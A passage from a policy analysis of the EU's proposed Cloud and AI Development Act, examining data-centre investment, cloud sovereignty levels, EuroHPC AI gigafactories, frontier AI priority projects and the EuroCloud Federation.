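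Private investors have announced much larger sums. In February 2025, Emmanuel Macron presented plans for €109 billion of AI investment in France, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investment company Brookfield. Later that year, Google announced €5.5 billion for Germany up to 2029. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €11 billion in a data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. A total would be misleading because the figures cover different periods and include some spending on things other than data centres.

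Electricity prices may influence investors more than a grant would. The Commission puts the average industrial price at 19 cents per kilowatt-hour in the EU and 9 cents in the United States. At full load, the illustrative 100 MW data centre would pay about €114 million a year more in the EU. A grant of €160 million, a tenth of the centre's construction cost, would cover the difference for only 17 months. The true difference is probably smaller, because the EU price is for medium-sized industrial users and a large data centre would pay less. Within the EU, Finland's price is 10 cents and Germany's is more than 27, which is a strong reason to train AI models in Finland.

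### Who would own the new capacity

None of the five criteria in Article 14 concerns ownership, and the zones would also be open to companies from any country. Most of the new capacity could therefore serve the three American hyperscalers that already have over 70% of the European cloud market. The European Commission expects large providers like these to account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. If they took the same share of the 25 GW needed to triple capacity, they would use about 16 GW, leaving 9 GW for everyone else.

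European ownership of the buildings would do little to change this. Operators that rent out space often lease it to hyperscalers because that brings a quicker return. A bank will lend more readily against a long lease signed by Microsoft than against the prospect of 50 smaller tenants. A European infrastructure fund may therefore own a data centre in which an American company runs all the servers. If the Commission wants to track European ownership of capacity, it will have to count buildings and computing equipment separately.

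European cloud providers can't easily finance sites of this size themselves. At €16 million per megawatt, OVHcloud's entire investment of €361 million in its 2025 financial year would pay for about 22 MW. The Commission writes that European investors have treated data centres as a niche, and that small providers outside the main hubs look particularly risky to lenders. Over the past five years, 58% of the world's data-centre investment went to the United States.

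The case for letting hyperscalers build is that they have the money and the customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google invested around €12 billion in European infrastructure in 2020. If the EU kept them out of the zones, it would almost certainly miss its capacity goal. European companies could also benefit, since a shortage of computing raises the prices they pay.

The case against strategic project status is that it would help the companies with the most money take the best land and grid connections faster. Connect Europe therefore wants the Commission to consider a project's contribution to European sovereignty, provider diversity and European-controlled capacity when it designates data centre strategic projects. Its members, Europe's telecoms operators, would be well placed to meet such criteria.

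This seems more workable than restricting the zones. The Commission would choose a limited number of projects to support, so it could favour European providers without stopping others from building. But the change would achieve little unless the status brought money or faster permits.

### How the sovereignty rules could affect investment

The Act's four cloud sovereignty levels apply to cloud services rather than data centres, but they could influence who invests in data centres because they determine which providers can sell to governments. According to the European Commission's impact assessment, level 1 requires the provider to be established in the EU, run the service from there and keep customers' data there unless the customer asks otherwise. American hyperscalers generally have services that would qualify. Level 2 adds protection against access or disruption by foreign governments,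 but a foreign-controlled provider can still qualify if it proves that its safeguards work. Level 3 generally requires EU ownership and control, with an exception for countries whose safeguards the Commission has recognised. Level 4 has no such exception and also requires effective European control of the software and the highest level of cybersecurity certification.

Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1. Governments would assess which of their activities need a higher level to protect public order. The Commission expects 70% of public-sector uses to need level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. It based these shares on discussions with three public authorities representing about 200 purchasing bodies, and checked them against national schemes such as France's. The figures are therefore an educated guess, and are shares of uses, not spending.

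CCIA Europe argues that the rules would close and fragment the market. In its statement, published by Peters, it calls levels 3 and 4 "closed-market requirements" and says that neither the EU nor any major technology-producing country meets the standard for recognition at level 3. It also objects to 27 governments making their own assessments. It supports tripling capacity but says this should be done by attracting investment. Providers that expect to lose customers under the rules have less reason to build data centres.

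The association's concern about fragmentation is reasonable. One government could assign hospital records to level 2 while its neighbour chose level 3, so an American provider might be able to sell the same service in only one of them. But a service recognised at a given level would have that status throughout the EU, so providers would avoid the separate national checks that some countries now require.

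The Commission estimates that hyperscalers could still compete for 90% of public-sector uses, although at level 2 they might need a European partner or costly safeguards. The claim that no international provider could satisfy the framework is therefore overstated. Private customers could also keep buying from hyperscalers. CCIA fears that Article 31 could force banks and energy companies to change suppliers, but the Commission says the article would allow companies in critical sectors to assess their needs without requiring them to do so. Losing the remaining 10% of public-sector uses seems unlikely to make a company like Amazon cancel a data centre in Frankfurt.

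Supporters of the rules believe assured public demand would help European providers to invest. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the CIA awarded Amazon's cloud business a $600 million contract in 2013 and larger government contracts with several providers followed. The Commission argues that these contracts gave American companies a secure income while they expanded their services. Banks could lend to a European cloud provider against a long contract with a ministry, as they lend to a landlord against a hyperscaler's lease.

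European governments have bought little cloud computing. In 2024, only 0.34% of the award notices on the EU's public tender portal concerned cloud and AI services. About 70% of public-sector uses still run on the authorities' own machines, and the Commission thinks close to half of these could move to the cloud. European providers could therefore win new public business without taking existing contracts from hyperscalers.

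However, the contracts would have to be large to finance many data centres. The Commission's recent tender for sovereign cloud services was worth €180 million, about a ninth of the estimated cost of one 100 MW site. The Commission also estimates that moving critical applications to more sovereign services could cost public authorities €3 billion to €15 billion. Much of that would go to staff time and running old and new systems side by side rather than to the companies building data centres.

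Irion (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism to CCIA's. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso of the digital-policy group Open Future, finds that the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up a European alternative. Only activities that matter for public order can require the higher levels, so about 70% of public activities would stay at level 1. For these activities, what looks like a minimum standard could become the most that buyers can require. For example, a city that wanted a European-controlled service for its billing system might be unable to demand one.

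Irion and Warso also point out that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" partnerships with American hyperscalers, and that the Commission could recognise more countries for level 3 after the Act became law. A European provider that borrowed to build for level 3 customers would therefore risk facing new competitors later. The levels don't cover hardware, so a service could reach level 4 on imported chips, while Article 14 would reward a data centre for using European ones.

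If the Commission's estimates are roughly right, Open Future's prediction is more convincing than CCIA's, because only 10% of public-sector uses would generally require European control. The Commission wants European providers to raise their share of the European cloud market from 15% to 30% by 2035. Without new measures, it expects their share to be between 10% and 17% in 2036. Demand from a tenth of public-sector uses can help a few specialised providers, but it is unlikely to double the whole industry's market share.

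Irion and Warso want lawmakers to allow higher levels for activities that don't affect public order, and to make using several cloud providers the default for public bodies. Both changes would give European companies a better chance of winning contracts they could borrow against. But those companies would need time to build, and a ministry that demanded level 3 before enough European capacity existed would have few suppliers to choose from and would probably pay more.

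## AI factories, gigafactories and shared public computing

Private companies would own most of the new capacity the Commission wants, but under a separate EU regulation, the EU and its member states also buy computing for researchers and AI developers. The Cloud and AI Development Act would add to that regulation by requiring governments to plan investment in public computing and the EU to give some of its computing time to projects that build advanced AI.

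### EuroHPC and its AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a body through which the EU and participating countries, including some outside the EU, buy and run supercomputers. For the largest machines, the EU usually pays up to half the cost, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. EuroHPC owns the machines, and national computing centres operate them. The EU and the countries divide the computing time roughly in proportion to what they paid.

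EuroHPC's most powerful machine is JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich. It came fifth in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The list probably makes Europe look stronger than it is, because it relies on operators to submit results and many companies don't enter their AI clusters.

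For AI, a more useful measure is the number of accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running models. Since sites use different chips, EuroHPC converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the gigafactories put JUPITER at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Other large EuroHPC machines have fewer or older chips. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona has 4,480 chips of the H100 generation, and LUMI in Finland has about 12,000 AMD chips of a 2021 design.

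An AI factory gives companies and researchers time on a supercomputer and staff who help them prepare data and train models. There are 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with two each in Germany, Spain and Poland. EuroHPC JU puts the investment at €2.6 billion. Another 13 countries have an "antenna", a smaller office that connects local users to a partner factory. The EU pays up to half of each antenna's costs, to a maximum of €5 million (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

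According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*, start-ups and small and medium-sized companies get computing and support free of charge. Because EuroHPC does not charge them for computing time, it has to ration that time through applications.

The EU doesn't necessarily have a new supercomputer for each of its 19 AI factories, because a factory can start offering advice before its machine arrives. EuroHPC's count of deployed supercomputers is also unreliable. In July 2026 EuroHPC listed 12, including Alice Recoque, a very large French machine, but in November it expected that machine in 2027.

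### What a gigafactory would be and who would pay for it

An AI gigafactory would be much larger than an AI factory and mostly private. A consortium of companies and investors would finance, build and run it, and the EU and member states would sign up in advance as customers. EuroHPC has been able to support such sites since January 2026, when the Council of the EU extended its mandate.

The tender is for up to seven gigafactories in two sizes, each built in two phases. The accelerator figures in the table are minimums, in H100-equivalents.

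| | Medium (4 sites) | Large (3 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Accelerators, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Indicative IT load, phase 1 | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Minimum IT load, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Member states would have to at least match the EU's contribution. Only the EU's phase 1 funding is firm, a total of €1 billion for all seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

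EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so seven would cost at least €28 billion to €35 billion. The €1 billion the EU has firmly committed and the matching €1 billion from member states would cover 6% to 7% of that. The InvestAI programme's headline figure of €30 billion includes €20 billion that the EU hopes to attract from private companies.

If the phase 2 money never came, each site could stay at 25,000 to 40,000 accelerators. That is 1 to 1.7 times as many as JUPITER has, while EuroHPC defines a gigafactory as having at least three to four times as many. A consortium with enough customers could still expand with its own money.

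The EU's contribution also can't exceed 17% of a site's spending on computing equipment. Suppose a large gigafactory cost €5 billion, including €4 billion for computing equipment. The EU could pay at most 0.17 × 4 = €0.68 billion, well below the table's €1 billion limit for the two phases combined. If member states matched this, public purchases would total €1.36 billion, and the consortium would have to recover the other €3.64 billion, plus running costs, from other customers.

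Earlier plans let consortia choose between an upfront grant and a promise to buy computing time, according to EuroHPC JU. The tender offers only the second option, and the EU and member states would pay over five years from the day the site opens. This protects taxpayers if a consortium fails to build. But the consortium must borrow more at the start, which is easier for a large company than for a group of start-ups.

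### How much of a gigafactory the public would get

The public share of the computing in phase 1 would be fairly small. At an assumed price of €2 per accelerator-hour (one accelerator running for one hour), the €200 million of EU and national money for a medium site would buy 100 million hours. Over five years, 25,000 accelerators can supply 25,000 × 8,760 × 5 = 1,095 million hours, so public authorities would get about 9%. The same calculation for a large site gives 11%.

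At a medium site, half of the public share would go to platforms on which developers train and adapt their own models, and half to ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and smaller companies that have no AI specialists. At a large site, the split would be 60 to 40. EuroHPC could change the mix in later contracts.

Each member state would decide who uses the computing time it has bought. A government could give it to universities, hospitals or start-ups, so two countries with equal shares might offer very different access. Member states that don't host a gigafactory could buy time at one elsewhere.

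The consortium would sell everything else commercially, including to customers outside Europe. It would have to screen requests for access, and a public governance body would have to approve any agreement with a non-EU customer that raised security concerns.

### The tender so far

EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the deadline had moved to 3 December because no bids had come in. This is weak evidence that companies weren't interested, since they usually submit bids for large tenders in the last few days.

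On 5 November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and commit their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The large sites kept the December deadline, which has now passed. It is unclear how many consortia bid. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

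Eighteen member states have signed the agreement on joint purchasing, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. They include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands, Austria or Belgium. A government that commits money must support a winning site anywhere on its territory and has no say in which consortium wins. EuroHPC keeps governments out of the selection partly to avoid problems with state aid rules.

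At least two groups have announced plans to bid. One is a consortium of Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). It would link four sites, in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia), Valmiera (Latvia) and Sweden. Under the tender rules, at least one site would have to reach 75,000 accelerators by itself, so the group can't spread the computing evenly.

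Portugal's bid centres on the port of Sines and includes up to €200 million of national money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That is the amount a large site needs from member states in phase 1. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce says German investors are interested but worry about bureaucracy.

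The winners would have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open their sites. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. If evaluating the medium-sized bids and signing the contracts took four months from February 2027, those sites would have until December 2028 to open.

### How the sites compare with private ones

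Even a large gigafactory would be small compared with the sites of leading American AI companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 100,000 H100 chips at its site in Memphis, Tennessee, by September 2024, after installing them in about four months. The following year it had roughly 200,000 accelerators there. An EU site is unlikely to have 100,000 H100-equivalents before 2029, because the consortium has up to 12 months to expand once phase 2 funding is available.

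The minimum power capacity for a large gigafactory is 150 MW. OpenAI and its partners planned eight times as much, about 1.2 GW including cooling, for a single site in Abilene, Texas.

The seven gigafactories together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, 25 times as many as JUPITER. But a developer couldn't easily use them as one machine, because accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results during training, and long distances between sites slow that down. EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, which helps to spread jobs and expertise but does little for a developer that needs one very large machine.

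A site of 100,000 accelerators could still train a capable model. It could supply 216 million accelerator-hours in 90 days, whereas Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. A European developer's main difficulty would be getting the whole site for three months, since the consortium would have sold most of its computing time to other customers.

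### Where the gigafactories fit alongside the zones

The Commission intends the gigafactories and the acceleration zones to serve different purposes. In the proposal's opening memorandum, it describes AI factories and gigafactories as a way to give businesses and researchers access to powerful computers for AI. It wants general cloud and data-centre capacity to expand alongside them, so that organisations throughout the economy can use AI. For example, a university might train a medical model at an AI factory, and a hospital might then run it every day on an ordinary cloud service.

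That division isn't strict, because gigafactories would also run finished models on a large scale, and a private data centre in a zone could train models. A gigafactory selling a chatbot service to companies would compete directly with cloud providers and would have the advantage of a guaranteed public customer.

The gigafactories would contribute little to the aim of tripling capacity. At the minimum IT loads for phase 2, the seven sites would add 930 MW (four at 120 MW and three at 150 MW), about 4% of the almost 25 GW needed. EuroHPC's definition of IT load seems to include some supporting equipment, so the comparable figure may be lower. The sites matter more for AI, because only about 1.5 GW of the EU's capacity in 2025 was ready for dense racks of AI chips.

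A gigafactory in an acceleration zone would get the 12-month permit limit and the baseline permit, because Articles 10 to 13 apply to data-centre projects in the zones and make no exception for sites with public customers. It might also qualify as a data centre strategic project, since supporting research is one way to meet the criterion on public functions.

The zones would come too late for phase 1, however. If the Act entered into force at the start of 2028, governments would designate zones around the middle of that year, when the first gigafactories should already be opening. The zones could help more in phase 2, when sites would have to grow from 50 MW or less to at least 120 or 150 MW. But a 12-month permit procedure would take up all the time consortia have to expand. A careful consortium would therefore apply for permits and a larger grid connection long before the EU released the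 money.

Governments would also have to be careful about promising a zone to a particular bidder. EuroHPC tells them not to favour any future bidder, and Article 11(2) of the proposal would require them to allocate land and power in a zone on non-discriminatory terms. They could publish one offer open to all bidders, or wait until EuroHPC had chosen the winner.

### What national strategies would have to include

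Article 7 would require each member state's cloud and AI strategy to cover investment in powerful computing facilities, including AI factories, gigafactories and quantum computers. Governments would have to send their strategies to the Commission within three months of adopting them and assess them at least every three years. The AI Board, a group of national representatives set up under the AI Act, would help coordinate the strategies.

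Article 7 sets no minimum investment and doesn't specify whether every country needs measures for all three kinds of infrastructure. Malta will probably never host a gigafactory, but it could comply reasonably well by buying computing time at one in Italy. A larger country could describe investments it had already announced without adding new ones.

The strategies would be due a year after the Act entered into force, which would be the start of 2029 on the faster legislative schedule. EuroHPC will have chosen the gigafactories long before then, but the strategies could still influence phase 2, which needs up to €4 billion in matching money from member states. Banks could better judge whether the expansion would happen if a strategy set a yearly budget for this money, rather than making a general promise to "support AI gigafactories".

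### Frontier AI priority projects

The proposal defines frontier AI as versatile models or systems that "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art". Article 8 would let the Commission recognise certain projects as frontier AI priority projects, which would have a claim to public computing time under Article 9.

A project would first have to be selected in an open call and support the third "grand challenge" in Annex I, which Article 8 links to frontier AI. The grand challenges are large initiatives on technological and industrial problems of strategic importance to the EU. For the third, the objective in Article 4 is to develop frontier models as "strategic assets", including in cybersecurity. The Commission could change which projects qualify without proposing a new regulation by amending Annex I through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that Parliament or the Council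 can block. Any amendment would have to keep to the objectives in Article 4.

The project would also have to meet three conditions:

- it is a pioneering project that supports and scales up frontier AI technologies
- at least three member states take part, and the body running it is a European digital infrastructure consortium or is otherwise eligible for EU funding
- the participating member states pool computing time and other resources for it.

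A European digital infrastructure consortium is a legal entity that member states can set up to run a joint digital project. A private AI company could probably also apply if it were eligible for EU funding, but it would need three governments willing to contribute. This requirement would favour companies with good political connections and make it harder for one government to present a weak national project as a European one.

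What counts as frontier AI changes as models improve. A consortium that applied in 2029 planning to match that year's best models could easily fall behind before it finished training. Article 8 doesn't specify how close a model has to come to "approach" the state of the art. Unlike Article 14 on data centre strategic projects, it also has no rule for withdrawing the status if a project no longer meets the conditions.

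### An example in accelerator-hours

Under Article 9(2), the EU would have to at least match the computing time that member states contribute to a frontier AI priority project, but only if enough capacity is available within the EU's share of "European high performance computing access time".

If three countries pooled 6 million, 3 million and 1 million accelerator-hours for a hypothetical project, the EU would have to contribute at least another 10 million. JUPITER alone can illustrate the EU's yearly share. Its 24,000 H100-equivalents, running without a break, would supply about 210 million hours a year, so the EU would have 105 million if it owned half of that time. The table shows what happens if the EU has already promised 75 million or 99 million of its hours to other users.

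| Million accelerator-hours | Enough time | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled by the three countries | 10 | 10 |
| EU share not yet promised | 30 | 6 |
| EU contribution required | 10 | 6 |
| Total for the project | 20 | 16 |

Twenty million hours is about two-thirds of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Developers also need computing for experiments and failed runs before the final training, so the project would probably have to train a smaller model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using only about 2.8 million hours for the final training of its V3 model in 2024, which suggests that a skilled team could still do a lot with 20 million.

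In the shortage, the project would lose 4 million hours if the EU kept its promises to other users. If the EU cut those users' time instead, they would lose the equivalent of the full allocations of 80 start-ups with 50,000 hours each. Article 9 doesn't specify whether promised but unused time counts as "available". EuroHPC would find it hard to take time back from users halfway through their work, so new applicants would probably be the first to get less time.

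The wording of Article 9 suggests that frontier projects would come next. The EU and member states "shall ensure" sufficient computing for them, within the limits of available capacity. For industrial AI, physical AI (such as robots and self-driving vehicles) and public-sector AI, they would only have to "endeavour" to provide it. The article doesn't mention climate scientists or other researchers who use the same supercomputers for simulations. It also has no rule for dividing scarce computing time between two frontier projects.

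There are practical problems even without a shortage. A chip from 2020 may do only a third as much work in an hour as an H100. Article 9 doesn't define the unit of computing time, so the EU could match 10 million hours on JUPITER with 10 million on much older hardware. The countries' contributions may also be split across three machines, which would let the project run separate experiments but not one large training run.

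Gigafactories could ease the shortage. At €2 per accelerator-hour, the EU's firm €1 billion would buy 100 million hours a year for five years, almost half of JUPITER's annual capacity. It is unclear whether this would count as "high performance computing access time" under Article 9. The tender requires gigafactories only to make their best efforts to offer large, undivided blocks for training big models. A frontier project that needed 20,000 accelerators at once might therefore have to wait for commercial customers to finish.

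### Doubts about demand, control and delays

Public money can pay for a gigafactory's first years, but the site needs many other customers to survive. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) questions whether enough of them will be European. Bidders must show customer interest, for example through letters of intent, but it can come from companies anywhere. The tender specifically allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers, the large buyers that make a project financially viable. The services they run at the site may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions.

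If an American hyperscaler leased 60% of a gigafactory and public authorities bought 10%, only 30% would be left for other customers. The building would be in Europe and a European company would coordinate the project, but European developers might have to buy most of their access from the hyperscaler, in which case the EU would have helped finance the kind of dependence it wants to reduce.

The tender contains some protection against this. Bidders must explain how they will manage the risk of relying on a few customers and present a dated plan for attracting more of the European AI industry. A European-controlled company must coordinate each consortium, and EU-based staff must run the critical systems. Bidders also need a plan to have a European-controlled software stack in place within four years of opening. These rules would limit what a foreign customer could do to the site, but they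 wouldn't create European demand.

The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) wanted stricter rules. In a March letter with the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, it asked EuroHPC to exclude consortia in which non-European hyperscalers hold a dominant or controlling position, and to give European users priority. The rule on European coordinators meets part of the request about control, but a hyperscaler with no stake in a consortium can still influence it heavily as its biggest customer.

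Open Future also objects to the choice of technology. By paying for very large sites before the demand exists, the EU is betting that European companies and researchers will need this kind of computing. Many may be better served by small models that run on ordinary servers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, has called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to Verdict. Her argument is strongest for developers of large models, who can't work without large clusters, but Europe has few such companies. For everyone else, cheaper access to existing models may be more useful, and half of the initial public time at medium sites would go to such services.

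In a 2024 report on AI, the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, found that EU-funded help for smaller companies, including testing facilities and platforms for sharing data and tools, had started late and had so far led to only modest use of AI. The auditors looked at earlier programmes, so their findings don't show that the AI factories are failing. But the factories serve many of the same companies, and free computing is of little use to a company without staff who know how to use it. The advice desks and antennas are a sensible response. Judging whether they work would require EuroHPC to publish how many computing hours companies use and how many companies go on to pay for computing elsewhere.

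The gigafactories are also late. EuroHPC had planned to open the tender in February 2026 at the earliest but opened it at the end of July, and bids for the medium sites are now due in February 2027. The minimum of 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents stays the same, while companies elsewhere keep building larger clusters with better chips. Each month of delay makes the minimum cheaper to reach, but a site that only meets it will be further behind those clusters when it opens.

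EuroHPC can reasonably reply that it needs firm national commitments before it signs five-year contracts. A winning consortium whose government then failed to pay would be worse off than one that had waited three months. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points to the small amount of committed money and the dependence on American chips, two weaknesses that more time alone won't solve.

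### The link to the Chips Act 2.0

The Chips Act 2.0, the other legislative proposal in the June package, is meant to address the dependence on imported chips. It would promote investment in advanced semiconductors and connect chip producers with the industries that buy from them. The Cloud and AI Development Act would add to demand for European chips by supporting AI servers based on processors designed and made in the EU (Article 4) and rewarding data centres for installing European hardware (Article 14).

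Gigafactories could become major customers for European chips, but the tender only encourages bidders to consider using them by phase 2. It also favours the latest and most powerful processors, which European companies don't yet make. A requirement to use European chips in 2028 would probably make the sites slower and more expensive than their competitors. A more realistic start would be a smaller order of chips for running trained models, since these don't have to match Nvidia's best.

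Even that depends on chip factories that Europe may not have in time. The EU wants a 20% share of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that it was very unlikely to reach this target, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%.

### The EuroCloud Federation

The EuroCloud Federation, set out in Articles 34 to 36, would let public sector bodies share data centres that they don't fully use. The proposal defines these bodies to include national, regional and local authorities and organisations governed by public law, such as many universities and hospitals.

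Sharing data centres saves the most capacity when members are busy at different times. Suppose a tax office needs 8 MW of IT load in spring and 3 MW in autumn, while a university needs the reverse. They would need 16 MW in total with separate data centres, but only 11 MW with a shared one. The saving would disappear if both were busiest in spring, so a federation of 50 tax offices would save very little capacity.

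The federation would be open only to the public sector. Public bodies normally have to hold a tender before they buy a service, but EU procurement law makes an exception for authorities that cooperate on public tasks and do little business on the open market. If a private cloud provider could join, it could sell services to the other members without competing for their business. Private companies could still win contracts to supply the members' equipment and software.

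Keeping companies out also limits what the federation can offer. A small town may find that its partners have spare storage but no AI accelerators, so it would still have to buy AI services from a commercial provider. Members would also need to agree on who pays for the electricity, who is responsible if data leaks, and whether the owner of a machine can take it back in an emergency. A hospital is unlikely to move patient records to another city's servers until these terms are settled.

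Sharing could free up a modest amount of computing. By the Commission's estimates, public-sector capacity is about 1.5 GW. If sharing made 10% of that usable, it would provide 150 MW, equivalent to one and a half data centres with 100 MW of IT load each. This would cost little and could come sooner than a new building with a grid connection, but it would be a one-off gain of less than 1% of the 25 GW needed to triple capacity.

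Membership fees wouldn't pay for new data centres either. For example, 59 members paying €75,000 a year would raise about €4.4 million, and 87 members paying €30,000 a year would raise about €2.6 million. Either sum could support a small office and the software that matches spare machines with users, but at the earlier estimate of €16 million per megawatt, even the larger sum would build less than 0.3 MW. If members' demand kept growing, they would eventually use up the spare capacity and have to build or rent more.
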